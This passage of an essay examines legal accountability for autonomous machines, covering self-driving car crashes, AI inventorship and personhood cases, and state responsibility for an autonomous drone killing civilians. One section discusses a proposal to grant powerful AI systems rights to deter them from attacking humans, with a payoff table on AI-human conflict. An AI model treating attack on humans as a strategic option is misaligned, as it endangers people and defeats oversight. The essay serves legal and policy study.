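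Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages and that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash.

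Someone did answer for the death, so in that sense there was no gap in responsibility. However, the criminal law reached only Vasquez, the person closest to the machine. Her conviction wasn't unfair, since she had agreed to watch the road and didn't. But it was incomplete, because a company creates much of the danger when it knows operators will become inattentive and still makes one of them the only safeguard.

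### The Tesla verdict

A civil jury can divide responsibility more finely. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

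McGee had been careless and had been pressing the accelerator. But Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains why the judge still let a jury consider Tesla's design. Drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. The system also disabled itself if a driver ignored its warnings, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. This had happened to McGee 23 times in three months, including once on that journey. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that he testified he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

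In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, out of a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside a car's lane could make cars stop for no reason, and that such verdicts will discourage companies from developing safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the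 punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The Chamber's argument about braking is reasonable, but the case against Tesla doesn't depend on it. Since 2017, Cadillac had been selling a car whose driver-assistance system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. McGee might have crashed in a car like that too, since he was speeding and looking for his phone, but he would have had less reason to believe it was driving itself.

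Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time and finds that none of them can bear the whole responsibility. But responsibility can be divided, as the verdict divided it between McGee and Tesla for the crash. The lieutenant, the colonel and the manufacturer could likewise each be partly to blame for the bus. Dividing blame works less well in criminal law, where a prosecutor has to prove a complete offence against each defendant.

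Both road cases involved a person whose job was to watch the machine, but a robotaxi run by the company Cruise had nobody at the wheel when it hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car had thrown her into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi dragged her about six metres after hitting her. She survived. Cruise later admitted giving the authorities a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for misleading investigators, not for injuring her.

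### Compensation and blame

The families of the people killed on the bus may want several different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain what they did, in the public accountability of officials, and in people's sense of a duty to prevent harm. Families may also want money, which a reform can provide without closing any of these gaps.

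Heyns suggested that armies could assign responsibility for a weapon before they use it. Britain has done something similar for cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which the government is still putting into effect, the person in the driver's seat will not be criminally liable for how an authorised car drives itself. A company will answer to regulators instead, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime. An officer might likewise have to read the drone's test results before signing for each mission. This could close the moral gap if she understands the risks and can refuse to launch. Otherwise, signing would only make her the scapegoat if the drone killed unlawfully.

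Heyns also proposed recording every lethal operation and reviewing all the footage, regardless of who died. Recordings can show who was responsible, if anyone was. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within hundredths of a second because a camera had filmed Vasquez and the car had stored its data. But someone independent needs to keep the records. In the Tesla case, *The Washington Post* reported that an expert for the victims recovered crash data that the company had said it couldn't find.

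Under strict liability, whoever makes or uses the weapon must pay for unlawful harm even if nobody proves they were at fault. The families would be much more likely to receive money, and the manufacturer would have a reason to make its drones safer. But strict liability does not close the moral gap, because it is designed to work without establishing whether anyone did wrong. A rich army might also treat the payments as a running cost.

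In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that the use of autonomous weapons could lead to serious violations of humanitarian law without anyone having the intent that a war crime requires. She proposed treating these violations as "war torts", for which the state that used the weapon would be liable to pay compensation. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order someone to pay without convicting anyone of a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful attacks.

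War torts would do more than an ordinary insurance scheme. If the attack on the bus were ruled unlawful, the families would have public recognition that their relatives had been wronged, and the army might have to explain what happened. Crootof meant war torts to supplement criminal law rather than replace it. States would have to agree to the system first, and those that use the most drones have the least reason to. A payment from the treasury also wouldn't show whether the colonel had read the test report.

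If he had read it and ignored it, only a criminal trial would be an adequate response, and the Rome Statute might not allow one. A new offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon would fill this gap, much as the ban on recruiting child soldiers does. Prosecutors would have to prove that he knew of a serious risk to civilians and took it without sufficient reason, but not that he expected the drone to attack that bus.

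No offence could fairly cover the case where everybody was careful. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too quickly. The lieutenant may be in a similar position. She can still meet the families and tell them what she knew when she launched the drone, without blaming the machine.

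## Have courts and legislatures treated machines as agents or persons?

The families of the people killed on the bus could sue the drone's manufacturer but not the drone. Only a legal person, meaning anything the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name, can own property, make a contract or be a party to a lawsuit. Human beings and companies are legal persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that machines are not, wherever the law has settled the matter. Most of the disputes have concerned patents, plane tickets and job applications rather than deaths, but they show whom judges hold responsible when a machine acts.

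### A bundle that comes in different sizes

The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that lawyers often think of legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties. The usual bundle includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued, but different persons hold different bundles. A company can own a factory but can't marry, and a baby can inherit a house but can't sell it. A legislature could therefore give a machine a very small bundle, such as only a duty to pay compensation out of an insurance fund.

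Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons the law creates from persons it only recognises. The law creates companies and can dissolve them, while human beings exist whether or not anyone registers their birth.

In 2017 New Zealand's parliament gave legal personality to the Whanganui River, and two guardians, one chosen by the government and one by Māori tribes, act for it. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. The river would still exist if parliament abolished that legal person, so the case may be a weaker precedent for machines than it appears.

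Ships are even weaker precedents. A creditor can bring a case against a ship instead of its owner, but this procedure only lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown. The United States once brought such a case against 422 casks of wine, without implying that the casks had rights. A robot with human guardians would resemble the river, because its personhood would be a way of organising people, but there is no real precedent for a robot that conducted its own affairs.

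### The elephant in the Bronx Zoo

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked the New York courts to move an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. It relied on habeas corpus, a procedure for freeing someone from unlawful detention. New York's highest court refused by five votes to two, and Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote the majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*.

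DiFiore accepted that elephants like Happy have self-awareness, long-term memory and empathy, but held that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, regardless of their intelligence. She added that legal personhood is often tied to an ability to bear duties, which elephants lack. She also feared how a ruling for Happy would affect farming, medical research and pet ownership, and saw no clear standard for deciding which species would qualify.

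The campaigners pointed out that companies aren't human either. DiFiore answered that people act through companies, and that companies accept duties in exchange for their rights. Even so, courts have refused companies habeas corpus because a company can't be imprisoned.

A well-known weakness of the argument about duties is that newborn babies can't bear duties but are still persons. DiFiore replied that humans can bear duties as a species, while elephants can't, either individually or collectively. A machine might do better than Happy on this test if it could follow legal rules and pay damages from its own account. But like Happy, it would fail the test of being human, and it would probably have a weaker claim to sympathy.

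### Inventors and authors

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking patent offices to name his AI system DABUS as the inventor of a drinks container and a flashing light. According to The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, which presents his side, he wanted the patents for himself, on the principle that the owner of a tree owns its fruit. He has never claimed that DABUS is a person or should own anything.

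| Place | What happened to the application |
|---|---|
| South Africa | Granted in 2021 with DABUS as inventor, without an examination of whether the invention deserved a patent |
| Australia | One judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a larger panel reversed the decision |
| United States | An appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court held the same in 2023 |
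| Germany | The highest civil court required a human inventor in 2024, but held that causing the machine to invent was enough |
| India | The patent office refused in 2026, and Thaler appealed |

The British judges ruled that the Patents Act did not allow applications like Thaler's, because DABUS was "not a person, let alone a natural person", as Law360's *AI Can't Be Patent Inventor, Top UK Court Rules* quotes the judgment. They did not decide whether an AI can invent things. They rejected the comparison with fruit because that principle covers physical things and an invention is an idea. Thaler had made his position harder by stating on the forms that he was not an inventor, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023).

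The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) reports that the office required an inventor to be a natural or legally recognised person who could hold and transfer rights. Under that wording, making DABUS a legal person might change the answer in India, though it wouldn't in Britain or the United States. The case is now before the Delhi High Court, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position*.

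Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, naming another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. An appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that US copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to a widow or children, and requires a signature to transfer. Because "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," she reasoned, they also cannot meet the requirement that joint authors intend to combine their work.

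None of these features was essential by itself. Married women in the 19th century were authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. Millett reasoned that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. Congress could change the Act, so the ruling is little evidence of what machines can do. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

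### Machines that act for someone else

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and can bind them, as an estate agent or a company's buyer may do. Philosophers use the word differently, for something with aims of its own. An American model law of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person is aware of it at the time. But the official commentary treats the program as a tool, and the person who uses it is bound by the result.

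The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* concerned such a contract that went wrong. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused its software to buy ether for two customers at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. The seller was B2C2, a company that traded through its own program. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Under the law of mistake, the result depended partly on what the seller knew, but no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened.

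In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at what the programmer knew, up to the time of the trades. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback in case market data ran out. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, and ruled for B2C2. Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone wrong.

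The majority's approach suited this program because the program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output). Someone had chosen the price, so judges could ask why that person chose it. The approach is much harder to apply to software that has learned its own rules, like the software in the drone that attacked the bus, since there may be no programmer whose reasons explain the result.

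In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled on a dispute over wrong information from Air Canada's website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

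The ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* applied the word "agent" to a company rather than to its software. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's software, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making the company their agent. She warned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could gut anti-discrimination laws. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday denies discriminating, and these rulings did not decide whether it had.

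In all three disputes, the machine did work that a human representative might have done, and the judges looked for a person or company behind it. This required no theory of machine agency. It is also fairer to the people harmed, because a chatbot has no money to compensate them, for example by refunding a fare.

### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated ones might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would have given the robots a means of paying for that damage.

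That May, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, objected to giving robots legal personality. It argued that manufacturers would have less reason to be careful if the robot bore the liability instead. Experts in AI, law and other fields later called the idea ethically and legally inappropriate in an open letter. In October 2020 the Parliament itself proposed that any reform should begin by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since regulated AI mainly as a product.

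Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. The Law Commission notes that some commentators saw this as publicity, and there is little evidence that Sophia has exercised any rights.

### American bans

Several US states have instead barred AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of a person, according to FastDemocracy. Its sponsors had cited AI systems serving as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

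Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor wanted to stop anyone from using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). The bill apparently did not become law that session, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that by June he was talking about bringing back new versions of some of his ideas.

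A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare every AI system "nonsentient" and prevent it from owning property, marrying or serving as a company director. Owners and users would be responsible for the harm it causes, and developers could be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone.

That declaration is unnecessary. Companies feel nothing and are still legal persons, so a legislature can refuse personhood to machines without deciding whether they feel anything. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He complains that none of the state measures has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. He exaggerates when he calls the question permanently closed,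 because legislatures can repeal ordinary laws, though they may not get round to it. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, also consider the Ohio bill too broad.

These bans prevent machines from holding rights, but none of them would stop a police force from arming a robot, because people can let a machine make a decision without giving it rights.

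### Arguments for personhood

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered whether a program could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. He asked why it shouldn't hold the position itself if it invested a child's inheritance better and more honestly than human trustees did. One objection is that the program couldn't compensate the child for a mistake, but insurance could. Another is that it couldn't cope with unforeseen events, but that applies only to particular programs.

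Solum also discussed a machine that claimed constitutional rights for its own sake. He thought people would have good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved like one and science showed that processes like those in a human mind produced this behaviour. A machine serving as a trustee wouldn't have to pass this demanding test.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that future AI systems with their own goals and enough power to harm people should be allowed to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. They argue that these rights would give both humans and AI systems something to lose from a conflict.

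Here is how this could work, using invented numbers. Each pair gives the benefit to humans first and the benefit to the AI second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although peace would have given them 3 each. Suppose enforceable contracts let them trade, which adds 3 to each side's benefit from peace. Peace is then worth 6, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since 1 is more than 0. The rights therefore make a stable peace possible but do not guarantee it. They would fail against an AI so powerful that it could gain far more from attacking than from trade.

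The argument doesn't apply to a sentry robot or a targeting program, because neither needs to buy anything. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a right to be paid for work, not a right to judge anyone.

Alexander and colleagues worry instead about the law's consistency. If people want to leave money to companion robots or set them free, courts that must treat the robots as objects may produce increasingly strained rulings. Alexander and colleagues would consider recognising some advanced future systems as persons, but not all. The risk of strained rulings is a reason to watch for such cases, though judges have so far handled chatbots and trading programs quite well.

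### The liability shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant put the main case against personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but they fear that people would use the machine to escape their own obligations and that its victims would have nobody worth suing.

Company law already shows how separate legal persons can shield an owner's money. In the 1960s a New York businessman, William Carlton, divided his taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one cab injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky, the company that owned it had little beyond that insurance to pay him with. In 1966 the state's highest court held that he could not reach Carlton's own money merely because the companies had so little. A robotaxi firm could go further if every car were a legal person,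 since each car might own nothing except itself, and a serious crash would leave it worth very little.

A legislature could protect victims by requiring enough insurance for each machine, as the European Parliament suggested. But the law can require the owner to insure the machine without making the machine a person, so personhood would add little beyond making the machine the policyholder.

The Law Commission lists liability shields and the difficulty of arranging for a machine to hold money among the reasons against personhood. The reasons it lists in favour include filling gaps in responsibility, encouraging innovation, and giving AI systems an incentive to be safe. That incentive would work only if a system adjusted its behaviour to avoid losing money, and an engineer could instead train it directly to avoid accidents. The paper makes no recommendation. In July 2025 the Commission thought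 it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough to deserve legal personality, but expected the idea to attract more attention as the technology improved.

A machine might also get most of the benefits of legal personhood through a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that in the United States someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and resign as its only member, leaving a legal person with software in charge. Another scholar, Matthew Scherer, doubts that a company can survive without members, but agrees that two companies might achieve much the same result by owning each other. Tennessee's definition of a person wouldn't obviously prevent this, because the legal person would be the company.

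### What a company may not do

Software that controlled such a company could own missiles, but it would have no right to fire them at anybody. An arms manufacturer is already a legal person and can make weapons, sell them and sue customers who don't pay, yet if its directors voted to kill a competitor, they would be guilty of murder. A security company's guards may shoot to save a life, but that right comes from the law of self-defence, which also protects them off duty.

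Being a human person doesn't confer the authority to kill either. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy fighter because the soldier belongs to a state's armed forces. A court could try a civilian for murder for the same act, even though the civilian is also a person.

Authority over life can also exist without legal personality. A jury can't own property or sue anyone in its own name, but in most American states with the death penalty, it decides whether a convicted murderer may be sentenced to death. This power comes from the laws that govern how a court selects jurors, what evidence they hear and who can review the result. A legislature that wanted to give a machine similar power would have to justify that choice separately, whether or not the machine was a legal person.

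Personhood could make a difference in one situation, when someone attacks a robot. A police robot facing a man with a pistol may not shoot him merely to save itself, because it has no life to defend. If a legislature gave it the same personhood as humans, including a right to life, its lawyers could argue that it had acted in self-defence. That is a good reason to leave the right to life out of any set of rights designed for machines. Even a right to life wouldn't excuse the drone on the mountain road, since nobody on the bus was attacking it.

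## Which state must answer, and before which court?

A state can still be responsible for what its drone does, even though nobody can sue the drone itself and the officers and engineers behind it may have a good defence. Suppose a company in state A builds a drone and a company in state B trains its software. The air force of state C launches it from a base in state D to look for rocket launchers in state E, where C is fighting an armed group. The drone kills Nadia, a vet whose pickup truck is carrying irrigation pipes. C's tests had shown that the software often mistook pipes for rockets, but C sent the drone over farmland.

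Her brother Karim wants a state to answer for her death. He must show that the killing counts as the act of a particular state, a link lawyers call attribution. To claim a violation of her human rights, he must also show that this state owed her those rights, although she had never set foot in it. He also needs a court with the power to hear the case.

### Whose act the killing was

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules on attribution in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The Articles aren't a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as law. Under them, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

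Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. The drone is equipment, like a rifle, rather than an organ, so C answers for the conduct of the people who approved, programmed and launched it. Karim doesn't have to show that any of them is guilty of a crime, because C can be responsible for Nadia's death even if a criminal court would acquit everyone involved.

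Article 8 covers people who work for a state without being part of it. If C had hired a private company to fly the drone, the company's conduct would count as C's if the company acted on C's instructions or under C's direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, requires control over the particular operation. In 2007 it held that the Srebrenica massacre was not Serbia's own act, although Serbia had armed and paid the Bosnian Serb forces who carried it out.

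A group that depends completely on a state can count as one of its organs under Article 4. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the armed separatists in eastern Ukraine were "a mere instrument" of Russia. The court reasoned that states could otherwise avoid their obligations by acting through groups whose independence is fictitious.

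Article 8 refers to persons, so it doesn't fit the drone itself. The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska, whose 2023 article Shany and Shereshevsky cite, argues that the ordinary rules of state responsibility cover autonomous weapons. If future machines could rewrite their own rules, she suggests treating them much like state organs. That may be unnecessary, because someone in C's forces would still have decided to launch such a machine.

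### Malfunctions and surprises

Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders, so C would have a weak defence if it argued that it never told the drone to attack a vet. C would be responsible for a soldier who looted a shop against orders, so it could hardly deny responsibility for a drone that departed from its programming.

The Articles also excuse a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. But a state can't use this excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A state that launches a machine knowing it may behave unpredictably has arguably accepted that risk.

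A malfunction matters more to whether C broke a rule. If C had tested the drone thoroughly and a component in good condition had suddenly failed, the death would be attributable to C but might not be unlawful. C's main difficulty is that it knew about the pipes and did nothing.

In July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The European Court of Human Rights found that whoever fired it had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The court still held that Russia had violated the right to life, because neither the launcher nor its crew could adequately identify targets. The same reasoning would apply if software had made the mistake. A state can't use mistaken identity as a defence when the weapon it used was unable to identify targets adequately.

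### Help from A, B and D

The drone's manufacturer and the software company are private, so their conduct doesn't automatically count as that of A or B. But if A's government licensed the export, granting the licence was A's own act. D's decision to let C use the base was also D's own act.

Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of that act and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The official commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) adds that the helping state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 16 requires intent or only knowledge.

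If A licensed the drone before C had attacked anyone unlawfully, A is probably not responsible. It would be much more likely to be responsible if it kept sending spare parts after UN investigators had reported that C's drones repeatedly hit farm vehicles. B's link to the killing is weak if the company exported general image-recognition software, and stronger if B's government knew that the company was training it to find targets in E. D is the most likely of the three to be held responsible, because every drone takes off with D's permission.

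It is hard to prove what a state knew. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ found that Serbia was not an accomplice to genocide, because nobody had conclusively shown that it knew about the plan when it supplied aid. Autonomous weapons complicate this further. Even C didn't know at launch whom its drone would attack, so it would make little sense to require D to have known. A court could ask whether D knew that these drones kept making this mistake, but no international court has yet ruled on such a case.

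Karim might do better to accuse A, B and D of carelessness. In paragraph 22 of its general comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states must regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. Karim would then have to show that the three governments failed to take appropriate measures, not that they knowingly helped to kill anyone.

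### Whether C owed Nadia human rights

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state owes rights only to people within its "jurisdiction", which here means a link between the state and the person rather than a court's power to hear a case. The link is normally territorial, but Nadia died in E. If C is a party to the Convention, Karim has to show that her death falls within one of the exceptions judges have recognised.

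In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about a NATO air strike that killed 16 people at a television station in Belgrade. It held that being hit by a state's bomb did not by itself put someone within that state's jurisdiction. A state does have jurisdiction over people in territory it effectively controls and over people its agents have detained.

The court later widened the exceptions. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), it held that Iraqis killed during British security operations in Basra were within Britain's jurisdiction, because Britain had taken over responsibility for security there. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), it held Russia responsible for poisoning the former intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko in London. The court found that his killers had exercised physical power over his life in a situation of "proximate targeting", even though they had not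 detained him.

The court treated active fighting differently in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, also from 2021, which concerned the five-day war of August 2008. The court reasoned that when armies fight for control of an area in a "context of chaos", neither controls the area or the people in it. People who died in the bombing therefore fell outside Russia's jurisdiction, although relatives of prisoners could still bring complaints. The blog Strasbourg Observers (2025) says critics rightly attacked this judgment for putting battlefield conduct beyond the reach of human rights law.

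In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights moved away from that position. It found that Russia's attacks across Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 were extensive and strategically planned, and therefore "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". Because Russia attacked to take territory from Ukraine, it had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected, and they were within its jurisdiction even where Russian troops never arrived.

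The UN Human Rights Committee uses a simpler test for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under paragraph 63 of its general comment, a state's obligations extend to people outside any territory it controls if its military or other activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

| Test | Would it cover Nadia? |
|---|---|
| Control of territory | Only if C controlled the area where she died |
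| Responsibility for security (*Al-Skeini*) | Only if C had taken over security there |
| Power over the victim's life (*Carter*) | Doubtful |
| Fighting amid chaos (*Georgia v. Russia (II)*) | No |
| Planned campaign for territory (2025 judgment) | Only if the attack was part of one |
| Direct and foreseeable impact (paragraph 63) | Probably |

None of these tests expressly requires a soldier to be present, but the ones based on control developed largely from cases about patrols, checkpoints and prisons. The test in *Carter* is the most interesting one to apply to a machine. The drone had physical power over Nadia's life, but nobody in C had picked her out, whereas Litvinenko's killers had come to London to kill him. If "targeting" means choosing a particular person, a state could perversely weaken a victim's claim by letting software choose.

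The 2025 judgment also has an odd result. It would protect Nadia if C were trying to conquer her country, but perhaps not if C sent only an occasional drone, even though her situation would be the same in both cases. The court's emphasis on planning doesn't explain the difference very well, because states also plan isolated air strikes, often in great detail.

The impact test avoids this problem because it depends on what happens to the victim. The Committee used similar reasoning in a decision published in January 2021 about a shipwreck in the Mediterranean that killed more than 200 people. The boat was in Malta's search and rescue zone, but the passengers had called Italy for help, and the Committee found that they were within Italy's jurisdiction. In Nadia's case, the test results are the best evidence that her death was foreseeable.

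The test's breadth also gives governments a reason to resist it. A state that bombs an army barracks can foresee the effect on the right to life of everyone inside, so the test would place them all under its jurisdiction. But jurisdiction only means that the state must respect their right to life, and an attack that complies with the law of war will usually not violate it. A stronger objection is that states never agreed to the test. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and within its jurisdiction. In addition, the Committee can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted this procedure, and the United States, Britain, China and Israel have not.

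The date of an attack can matter as much as the legal tests. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022. The European Court of Human Rights can consider Russian attacks before that date, but not the autonomous drone attack that killed Tetiana Bubynets in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Her family may still be able to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but Russia would probably ignore its conclusions.

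### Finding a court

Even if C clearly violated Nadia's rights, Karim needs somewhere to take the case.

| Defendant | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| C | Courts of A, B, D or E | State immunity |
| C | ICJ | Only another state can sue, and C must have accepted the court's jurisdiction |
| C | A human rights court or committee | C must have joined the system, and Nadia must have been within its jurisdiction |
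| C | C's own courts | Judges may refuse to review military decisions |
| A, B or D | Their own courts | National law must recognise a duty towards foreigners abroad |
| The two companies | Usually their home courts | Proving fault, and special defences for military suppliers |

State immunity prevents one country's courts from trying another country for its official acts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. It found that immunity covered the conduct of armed forces in war, even when the crimes were extremely serious. Some courts have refused to follow this rule. Ukraine's Supreme Court ruled in April 2022 that Russia could not claim immunity in a case about a man killed in the war. Even if E's courts also denied immunity, they would struggle to collect any money for Karim, because separate rules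 protect most state property abroad.

At the ICJ, E's government would have to sue on Nadia's behalf. It may not want to if it invited C to attack the armed group. C must also have accepted the court's jurisdiction, and states often exclude military matters. Germany's 2008 declaration, for example, excluded disputes about sending its forces abroad and about the military use of its territory. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility.

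C can't claim foreign-state immunity in its own courts, but its judges may still reject Karim's claim. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan that killed many civilians. In a case over the strike, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that the country's law on compensation for official misconduct didn't apply to combat operations abroad. By contrast, a Dutch court held at first instance in 2022 that the Netherlands was liable for bombing an Afghan family's home in 2007.

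If Karim exhausts the remedies in C's courts, he may be able to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. C would still hold most of the evidence, including the drone's data and the test results, but the Court can draw conclusions from a government's silence, as it did when Russia refused to cooperate. It also found that Russia had failed to properly investigate the destruction of MH17. A duty to investigate is especially useful when a machine has killed someone, because no witness can tell relatives why it attacked.

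Karim's chances against the companies depend on where the companies are based. Under EU rules, he can sue a company in the member state where it is based, and the court will normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. He could also sue in E, but the companies may own nothing there, and courts in A or B may refuse to enforce a judgment from E.

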